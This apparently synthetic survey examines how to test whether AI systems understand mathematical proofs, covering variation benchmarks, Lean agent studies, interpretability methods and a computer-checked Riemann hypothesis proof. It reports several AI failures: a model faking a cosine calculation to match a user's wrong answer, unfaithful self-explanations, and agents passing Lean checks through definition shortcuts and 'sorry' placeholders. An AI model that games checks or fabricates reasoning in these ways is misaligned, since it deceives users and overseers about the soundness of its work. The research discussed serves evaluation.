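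Davies argues that early undergraduates' comprehension of proofs varies along a single dimension. If so, a lecturer can learn a lot from a few questions, because students who answer one kind well tend to answer the others well too. That may not hold for models, whose abilities can differ sharply, as Claude Opus 4.8's did between writing and judging proofs. An examiner would need to ask a model many questions of every kind, about many proofs, and should give the same questions to mathematicians for comparison. Even then, a model's good explanation of a step may not be the reason it wrote the step.

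## Testing understanding by changing the problem

An examiner can change the theorem and see whether the system changes the proof in the right places, instead of asking it to explain the proof. Someone who understands why a proof works knows which parts still hold after a change. Without that understanding, they may repeat a memorised proof for a claim that is now false. These variation tests extend the transfer questions in comprehension tests.

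### Four changes to one theorem

The table changes the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n in four ways.

| New claim | True? | What a reader who grasps the factoring proof can say |
|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ + 5n | Yes | It equals (n³ − n) + 6n, and 6 divides both parts |
| 6 divides n³ + n | No | It equals (n³ − n) + 2n, so the claim holds only when 3 divides n; for n = 1 the value is 2 |
| 30 divides n⁵ − n | Yes | It equals (n³ − n)(n² + 1), so 6 divides it, but the factor 5 needs a new argument |
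| 24 divides n³ − n if n is odd | Yes | n − 1 and n + 1 are now consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8 |

To show that 5 divides n⁵ − n, we can write the factor n² + 1 as (n² − 4) + 5. The expression then becomes (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2) + 5(n − 1)n(n + 1). The first term is a product of five consecutive integers, so 5 divides it, and the second term has 5 as a factor. A reader could fully understand the old proof without thinking of this step, but they should be able to say that the old proof still shows divisibility by 6 and that only divisibility by 5 is left to prove.

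The first three answers use the old theorem but not its proof, so someone who believes the theorem because a teacher told them could give all three. The fourth depends on the factorisation, which makes it a better test of whether the reader understands the proof.

A correct answer isn't enough to show understanding, because the remainder method settles all four claims without factoring. For n⁵ − n it takes thirty cases, which a computer can check easily. A system could also guess the 30 from two values, since n⁵ − n is 30 for n = 2 and 240 for n = 3. The examiner therefore has to read the working or require a particular method, as ProofRank does when it measures adaptivity.

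### The same problem without the old proof

A system that can prove open conjectures may solve the changed problem simply by searching again. To find out whether the old proof helped, the examiner needs a control in which fresh copies of the same system get the new problem without that proof. Three groups would be better than two. One gets only the new problem, another also gets the old theorem, and the third gets the new problem with both the old theorem and its proof. If the system solves 90% of the problems in every group, its success shows little more than that it is a strong solver. If it solves 20% with the theorem alone and 80% when it also has the proof, the proof must be helping.

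The control only works if the system hasn't seen the old proof before, which rules out a standard exercise like the one about n³ − n. The changed problems also have to be hard enough that the system often fails without help. If they aren't, the examiner could compare how many tokens each group needs.

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, came close to this design. They started from 75 inequalities with Lean proofs and changed each in two ways. For example, x + y ≥ 2√(xy) holds for all non-negative numbers. The first change copies the inequality with new variables and usually multiplies the copies, giving (x + y)(z + w) ≥ 4√(xyzw). The second alters the variables, for instance by squaring them, which gives x² + y² ≥ 2xy. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, tried the changed problems with and without the Lean proof of the original. The table gives the percentage it solved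 within 128 attempts.

| Original inequalities | Copied, without the proof | Copied, with the proof | Altered variables, without the proof | Altered variables, with the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-GM (compares averages) | 19 | 16 | 26 | 44 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 33 | 84 | 22 | 40 |
| Others | 28 | 56 | 29 | 60 |

Each figure covers 25 problems, so the one apparent decline amounts to less than a single problem. The proof helped a great deal in the other five comparisons. Zhao and colleagues stress the failures that remain and conclude that a proof of the original isn't enough to close the gap. Both readings fit the numbers. However, as with n³ + 5n, a solver can use the original theorem without knowing why it is true. The original proof also supplies working Lean code to copy. Without a group that saw only the theorem, the gain could come from either the theorem or the code.

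Some of the failures came from trouble writing Lean. OpenAI's o3 easily solved problems of this kind in ordinary prose, and the provers often described the right strategy in words but then didn't follow it in their code.

### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant facts

The best-known variation test uses school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. They also tested problems with an added fact that seems relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%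 on these problems, and the researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

Later work has weakened part of this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models on the versions with new names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the significant results. They didn't retest the problems that included irrelevant facts.

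*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with rewording and irrelevant sentences. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing this out. A system that offers a proof when asked to show that 6 divides n³ + n, which is false for n = 1, would be making a similar mistake.

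Newer models are harder to confuse with changes to the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 8%, while the scores of models with openly available weights fell much more. So the old finding that changing a name or adding a sentence makes language models fail no longer applies to the best systems. But reading a distorted problem correctly is a smaller achievement than knowing which steps of a proof depend on which assumptions.

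### Two wordings of one theorem

In Lean, a researcher can prove that two versions of a theorem are equivalent, which confirms that rewriting it did not change the mathematics. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, did this for the 488 competition-style problems in miniF2F. They had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 new versions of each problem, removed any that made it needlessly complicated or too easy, and kept about 5,700 for which Lean had confirmed the equivalence in both directions. In one original theorem, exactly two positive whole numbers satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and a rewrite replaces the inequality with (x + 2)² < 20.

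The table shows the percentage of problems each prover solved within eight attempts, both as originally written and in a randomly chosen rewrite. If a prover's success depended only on the mathematics, it would solve both equally often. Developers commonly use the validation problems to choose between versions of a model and keep the test problems for the final measurement.

| Prover | Validation: original | Validation: rewrite | Test: original | Test: rewrite |
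|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, writing the proof directly | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, reasoning first | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, reasoning first | 81.1 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, reasoning first | 73.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 66.5 |

The largest drop, 7.3 points, was on the validation problems. Olejniczak and colleagues take this as a sign that the prover depends on wordings its developers used to select it. Provers that reasoned first lost only about two points.

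The effect is much larger for some individual theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original version of several theorems, but it proved a reworded version of at least one of them in all 16 attempts. Luck can't explain that result, even if the researchers picked the case from thousands. Whether the prover finds a proof of such a theorem depends on details that have nothing to do with why the theorem is true.

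But part of the sensitivity comes from Lean. It doesn't automatically treat n + 1 and 1 + n as the same expression, so a proof that works for one may fail for the other until someone adds a step. A mathematician writing in Lean hits the same problem, reads the error message and fixes the proof. These provers wrote each proof in one go and couldn't correct it. They are also small models, far weaker than the systems behind the results of 2026.

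Other tests had similar results. In *MathAdv* (2026), experts rewrote problems by hand without changing the mathematics, and most models solved the original but failed the rewrite more often than the reverse, though the numbers are small. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that the share of miniF2F problems that none of four provers solved rose from 9.0% to 13.9% on mutated versions. The researchers had used the same kind of mutation to train their own provers.

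### Unfamiliar definitions

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the definitions a problem uses, whereas rewording keeps the concepts the same. Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* builds many standard objects from scratch, including the natural numbers, instead of taking them from Mathlib. *TaoBench* pairs 150 exercises from the companion with Mathlib translations, 33 of which human reviewers corrected.

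With 128 attempts per exercise, the best specialist prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, solved 73% of the Mathlib versions and 49% of Tao's. The gap averaged about 26 percentage points across the specialist provers. Some general models had smaller gaps. With 8 attempts per exercise, GPT-5.1 went from 65% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro from 61% to 46%.

The gap depends on how many definitions come with an exercise. When there were none, the specialist provers solved 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of the Mathlib ones. When there were ten or more, they solved 6% of Tao's versions and 53% of the Mathlib ones. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers can't apply unfamiliar definitions, even when the definitions are supplied.

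Another explanation for at least some of the gap is that new definitions come without supporting lemmas. Mathlib has thousands of lemmas about its own natural numbers, and commands that use them, but anyone who defines the natural numbers anew has to prove again that, say, m ≤ n + 1 follows from m ≤ n. In an exercise on induction that runs downwards from n, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but Tao's also required the model to rebuild basic facts about addition and order. A fairer comparison would supply the same supporting lemmas for both sets of definitions. If the gap remained, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause.

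### Left to choose the next step

In all these tests, someone else decides what the system should prove, but Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) left that decision to the agents in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*. They took nine Lean projects by teams of 1 to 61 people, including Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem and one on packing spheres in eight dimensions. For each of more than 6,000 commits (saved sets of changes), they restored the project to the state just before the commit and removed all later changes. They then told an agent to "take the next step in advancing this project" and compared its changes with those people had made.

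The three agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Codex with GPT-5.2. They had no time limit. In the table, "definition" means any named item in a project, including lemmas and theorems.

| | People | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified definitions that contained a `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Typical size of a modification, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
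| Edited definitions with no link to another one in the same commit | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Definitions added | 10,618 | 4,640 | 1,974 | 2,056 |
| Definitions removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

The agents mostly filled the gaps that people had marked with `sorry`, using large, isolated blocks of proof, and their edits dropped off sharply with distance from a gap. People made small changes to connected parts of the argument and often deleted earlier work. The largest share of their changes went to definitions two steps away from a gap. The researchers didn't check why, but they suggest that people may have been making the gap easier to close, for example by restating a lemma.

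Gyevnár and DeDeo also mapped which definitions rely on which. Basic definitions that use nothing else in the project are at the bottom of the map, and the main theorems are at the top. The agents tended to work near the top or the bottom. They were least likely to modify definitions about one to three steps above the bottom, or about three steps from a main theorem. People favored the top and bottom much less and worked more in the densely connected middle, which contains the intermediate lemmas and usually the core ideas of a proof.

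The agents and people also differed in how they treated code that is hard for a language model to predict. The agents avoided definitions with unpredictable statements. They favored unpredictable proofs and rewrote them in a more predictable form, whereas people's changes hardly affected how predictable the proofs were.

An obvious objection is that the instruction invited this. A `sorry` is the only explicit sign in the code that something is unfinished, and a project isn't complete until every `sorry` is gone. Gyevnár and DeDeo themselves call the agents' reading of the instruction "arguably not unreasonable". The people also had an advantage, because many had planned the work and knew why they had left a gap open. A capable newcomer given the same instruction might well start with the gaps too.

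This explains much of the 59–92%, but it explains the rest less well. The statistical model controls for whether a definition contains a `sorry`, and the agents still prefer the edges. They could still be choosing easy work, since the middle of a proof tends to be harder. There is also evidence that the agents misjudged some gaps. The human team later restated between 25% (Codex) and 48% (Claude) of the gaps the agents chose to fill, so proofs of the old statements would have been partly wasted. How bad that is depends on how often people restate gaps in general, including those they fill themselves.

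The study shows what agents do by default, which isn't the same as what they can do. To test what they can do, researchers could replay the commits with a more specific instruction, such as asking the agent to find and justify the change that would most help the overall argument. They could also ask the agent why each gap exists and whether its statement is likely to change. If the agents then started working on the middle of the proof, their earlier choices would reflect the original instruction rather than a lack of ability. Mathematicians new to a project could do the same task for comparison.

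### Passing, failing and human transfer

If a system solves a changed problem when given the old proof but usually fails when given only the theorem, that is good evidence that it understands the part of the proof that the change depends on. Without the theorem-only control, success shows only that the system can solve the new problem. The claim about odd n, for example, tests the factorisation but not whether the system knows why 2 and 3 must have no common factor, so a full test would need a change for each branch of the proof's plan.

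Failure is harder to interpret. The system may not have understood the proof, but it may also have lacked an idea the new problem requires, struggled with Lean, or not noticed that the old proof was relevant. People often miss such connections too. In experiments from around 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a military story and then try to solve a medical problem with a similar solution. Most of them understood the story well enough but didn't use it until someone told them it might help. An examiner should therefore repeat a failed question with a hint that the old proof is relevant. If the system then succeeds, it understood the proof but hadn't applied it.

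A fair comparison between AI systems and people needs people to take the same tests, with and without the old proof. Otherwise a system could fail a standard that many mathematicians would fail too. Researchers often make the plausible assumption that people would do well. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a school student's results wouldn't vary so much when only the names change if the student had real understanding, and Zhao and colleagues call their changed inequalities easy for humans.

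The most revealing errors are proofs of false claims, since a system needs no new idea to avoid them. If a system copies the factoring proof that 6 divides n³ − n to show that 6 divides n³ + n, which is false for n = 1, it doesn't know what the proof depends on.

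## Looking inside the model

A correct explanation may have little to do with how its author reached the answer. Suppose a student works out that 6 divides n³ − n by checking the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6, then writes up the factoring proof because the lecturer prefers it. The proof is valid and the student may answer questions about it well, so an examiner who sees only the answers can't tell that the student reached the result another way.

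On the ability account this needn't matter, because a student with the right abilities understands the proof however they came to believe the theorem. But examiners can test only a sample of those abilities, and knowing the process behind the answers helps them predict how the student or system would handle other questions.

### Reading activity and changing it

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can record all of them, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

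One way to read a model's activations is to train a probe, a small separate network that takes them as input and predicts something about the task. For example, researchers could record the activations just before a model starts to prove each of many divisibility theorems, and train a probe to predict whether the proof will use factoring or remainders. However, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that probing can confuse what the probe has learned with what the model represents. A powerful probe might itself infer the likely proof method from traces of the theorem's wording in the activations.

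Researchers therefore also change the model's activity and see what happens to the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They read its activity with the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a pattern of activity tends to raise the chance that the model will produce that word, now or later. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

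Their next experiment illustrates why reading isn't enough. They recorded the activity typical of a concept and split it into the part the lens picks up and the remainder, which made up about 93% of the variance. Swapping the first part for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in only 5%. A probe might find the concept in either part, but only the first has much effect on what the model reports.

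### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out the whole method a small network uses to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112, and if their sum is 113 or more, the answer is the sum minus 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, like a student who has memorised the exercises. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

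By then the network was adding numbers as angles, in the way that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock:

1. It converts each input a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each k and adds up the results.
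4. It chooses the c with the highest total.

For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so the total is 5 if the five count equally. A single value of k would separate the candidates poorly. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998. But its other four cosines are about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so its total is only 1.4.

The evidence for this method is that the network's activations rise and fall at these five frequencies and that its performance depends on them. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than it had with all of them.

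Looking inside the network also showed that the circular method built up gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, when training removed the memorised answers, so for a while the network failed the test despite having a general method.

Larger models seem to use related methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module inside a language model that adds on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, it separately computes the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and does the same for its other circles. But a result about one network may not hold for another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular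 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that different training settings can produce different mechanisms even for modular addition.

Negative results can also mislead. When researchers analysed networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found many frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to their using a form of analysis suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the network is analysed in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies appear, because it multiplies by adding exponents. Someone who finds no plan inside a prover may likewise have looked for it in the wrong form.

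### Explaining a sum that the model did another way

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at about 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

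The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded it for correct sums, however it found them, and for explanations like the ones people write. People can also be wrong about their own mental processes.

The mismatch doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition. Its explanation is a good reason to believe the answer is 95, even though it wrongly describes what the network did. The same can happen with a proof, so examiners should rely more on questions about the proof itself, such as what would fail without a certain lemma, than on asking why the system introduced it.

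Knowing the mechanism can also help testers choose questions. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models add with a shortcut that looks only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which gives no carry unless one arrives from the units, so the tens alone don't determine whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. The shortcut fails on sums of more than two numbers, which involve harder carries. Someone who knew only that a model usually gets two-number sums right might not think to test sums of three or more.

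The working that a model writes out before its answer may not give its real reasons either. Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues observed a simple case of this when they told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". So a model may have had a reason for a step in a proof even if its written working gives none.

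### Signs of later steps

A plan has to guide steps that the model hasn't written yet. The Anthropic researchers who studied addition also found signs of this. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". When writing rhyming verse, the model represented possible rhyme words before it began a line, and changing those representations changed the line. This is planning, though only over a single line, because the intended ending shaped the words before it.

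A model can also represent the goal in advance when it is faking an argument. In another of their examples, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. Internally, it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. A student who fudges a proof also knows where it has to end, so finding the goal represented inside the model isn't enough by itself to distinguish a planned argument from a faked one.

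Evidence on whether models plan longer chains of reasoning in advance is mixed. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites studies in which activity near the start of a model's answer predicted later steps, and one that concluded that reasoning is largely planned in advance, but it also describes findings that seem to conflict with these. Writing out its working helps a model a lot, which would be hard to explain if the model had planned every step at the start.

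*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a model's internal activity to predict its actions as it moved towards a goal. After the model had reasoned in writing, the best probe identified its next action about 66% of the time, more often than before it reasoned. But longer sequences of actions were easier to predict from its activity before the reasoning. If proofs work the same way, researchers should look for the plan early, because by the time the model writes a given line, its activity may mostly concern that line.

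It seems to be an open question whether a prover has a plan of its own in its internal activity. Two studies of Lean provers address related questions without looking inside the prover. *LeanProgress* (2025) trained a separate model to predict how many steps a proof still needs, using the written list of what remains to prove. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) puts a rough idea and a detailed plan in the prover's prompt and keeps them there throughout the search.

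### What a trace of a plan would look like

According to the plan account, a reader who understands a proof has reconstructed a tree of tasks. A trace of the plan inside a model should match that tree and affect more of the proof than the next line.

Researchers could start with new theorems that each have two quite different proofs, such as one by cases and one by factoring. They would put one of the two plans in the prover's prompt, as *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* does, and train a probe to tell from the prover's internal activity which plan it has. Then they would remove the plans and apply the probe to other theorems before the prover has written anything. They would also need a comparison model that reads only the text, like the one in *LeanProgress*. If that model predicted the method as well as the probe did, the probe might be picking up clues in the theorem rather than a decision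 by the prover.

The stronger test is to change the trace. If the researchers replace the pattern for one plan with the pattern for the other, the prover should write a different proof from beginning to end. They could also change a single branch. The arguments for 2 and for 3 in the factoring proof can go in either order, so swapping the patterns for these two tasks should swap the arguments and leave the final step unchanged. Deleting the task for 3 should leave the argument for 2 intact but make the conclusion fail. A network that only stored a list of upcoming phrases would be unlikely to respond in these ways.

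The trace should also remain when the names change. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a similar question with a disguised block-stacking puzzle. Its hypothesis is that, as a model reasons, its representations come to depend more on each thing's role in the puzzle and less on the usual meaning of its name.

If researchers found no such trace, the plan might still be in the model's written working or in notes shared by a group of agents, just as mathematicians keep much of a long plan on paper. Finding a trace would not be enough to show understanding, because Hamami and Morris require someone who understands a proof to be able to reproduce the decisions behind its plan. Researchers would also have to find what made the prover choose that plan over another.

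Finding a trace of a plan would also not persuade people who think that grasping a proof requires conscious experience. They already accept that computers contain patterns of numbers that affect other patterns, and the trace would be one more. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the term "global workspace" from a neuroscientific theory of conscious access but take no position on whether their model has subjective experience.

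### How far the methods reach

Researchers could describe Nanda's network completely because it has one layer and one task. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to do the same for large language models, but Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

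Others are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If so, individual neurons are easier to understand than many researchers had feared. But a proof's plan is a relation among many parts, and researchers would still have to work out how those parts fit together.

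Lindsey reports more success in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its model monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The Jacobian lens translates activity only into single tokens, so it might show "nine" or "Texas" but can't show "reduce the problem to six cases". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that finds the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably.

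In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activity into whole descriptions, which would suit plans better. They train two copies of a model together. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. A closer match brings a higher reward. This favours informative descriptions, but nothing in the training explicitly rewards true ones. If a description said that a prover intended to reduce a theorem to six cases, researchers would still have to test it by changing the activity and seeing whether the proof changed too.

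All of these methods need direct access to a model's activations, so outsiders couldn't use them on the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts.

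## Trust in a proof that a computer has checked

Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians accepted the theorem within a day, even though nobody had tested whether Claude understood the argument and its human partner admitted that he didn't yet understand all of it.

### The proof and its length

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge published a four-page announcement and 175,187 files of Lean code. The announcement describes how the ideas developed from early October, but the proof is only in the code. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

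According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. He released a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and some entries in his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that he thought might make no sense.

Alpöge decided not to release a prose version because it would have been unreadable. Its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. He gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) repeated the figure. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days after the release that this number was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he added, "I bet most is unnecessary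 in the end".

Checking the proof went much faster than reading it. Two independent checkers had accepted the whole proof before midnight on the day of its release, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Rubinstein had also run a second checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the main theorems depend on, and it found no errors.

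None of these people had to follow the argument. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### What people have worked out since

Alpöge's guess about unnecessary material was right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two shorter editions of the proof. The readable one has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same statements, and six checkers accepted it. This is close to the test of asking a system to revise its own proof, but people took part, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

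Naskręcki's atlas sets out the plan of the argument. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers s at which the function equals 0. Apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, they should all have real part ½. The proof has three parts:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as we like. This holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y.
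2. If there were a zero with real part greater than ½, the sum would have to break this bound somewhere in such a range. So there is no such zero.
3. The remaining zeros come in pairs s and 1 − s. A zero with real part less than ½ would have a partner with real part greater than ½, which part 2 rules out.

The atlas describes the second and third parts as well understood. The difficulty is in the first, which applies a technique called a theta lift about √x times in a row.

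Attempts to explain the proof have so far left this first part incomplete. Rubinstein's guide derives the hypothesis from an upper bound of this kind but doesn't fully prove the bound. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the crucial arithmetic estimate unproved. McBurnett lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude, that specifies which steps it takes on trust. So mathematicians can now explain why the bound implies the theorem, but they still depend on the code for a full explanation of the bound.

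Many would like that explanation. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### The kernel, the axioms and the statement

Because the kernel checks only the code, a reader can trust the result without trusting its author or following the argument. The reader still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement.

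Any checker could have a flaw that lets a false proof through, but several independently written ones are unlikely to share it.

The axioms are the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept this. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, however deep in the code it is. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) names the three standard ones:

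- `propext` says that two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to have one.
- `Quot.sound` lets an author treat equivalent objects as equal, as when ½ and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

Rubinstein found that the theorems in Alpöge's code depend only on these three axioms. An unfinished step marked `sorry` would have appeared in the list as an extra axiom.

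That leaves the statement. In slightly simplified notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a Lean function must have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes this artificial value from the statement.

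A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how people wrote the definition and the statement before a proof existed. They also proved known results about these functions, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions were wrong. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. This evidence makes an error in the statement very unlikely.

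### Proving the wrong theorem

For a new theorem, the people or systems that write the proof often write the statement too. Suppose an author wants to prove that 6 divides n³ − n but enters the two terms in the opposite order:

```
theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n - n ^ 3
```

In the theorem, 6 ∣ n − n³ means that 6 divides n − n³. The order of subtraction doesn't matter in ordinary mathematics, because n − n³ is the negative of n³ − n. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, and subtraction gives 0 whenever the answer would be negative. Since n³ is never smaller than n, Lean evaluates n − n³ as 0 for every n. Every number divides 0, so the theorem is trivially true, and would still be true with 1,000 in place of 6. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the symbol for the integers, fixes the error.

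The kernel would accept a proof of this statement, but a person could catch the mistake by having Lean compute the value at n = 2, which should be −6 but comes out as 0. They could also change the 6 to a 7 and see that the proof still works. Someone who read the proof would notice that it never uses any property of 6, so understanding a proof can help a reader check the statement.

AI systems do make errors like this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a group of agents that got Lean to accept 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for relying on a placeholder like `sorry`. Listing the axioms each proof uses would expose the placeholders, but someone has to read the definitions to find the shortcuts.

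Sometimes the code correctly proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean" could easily assume it did.

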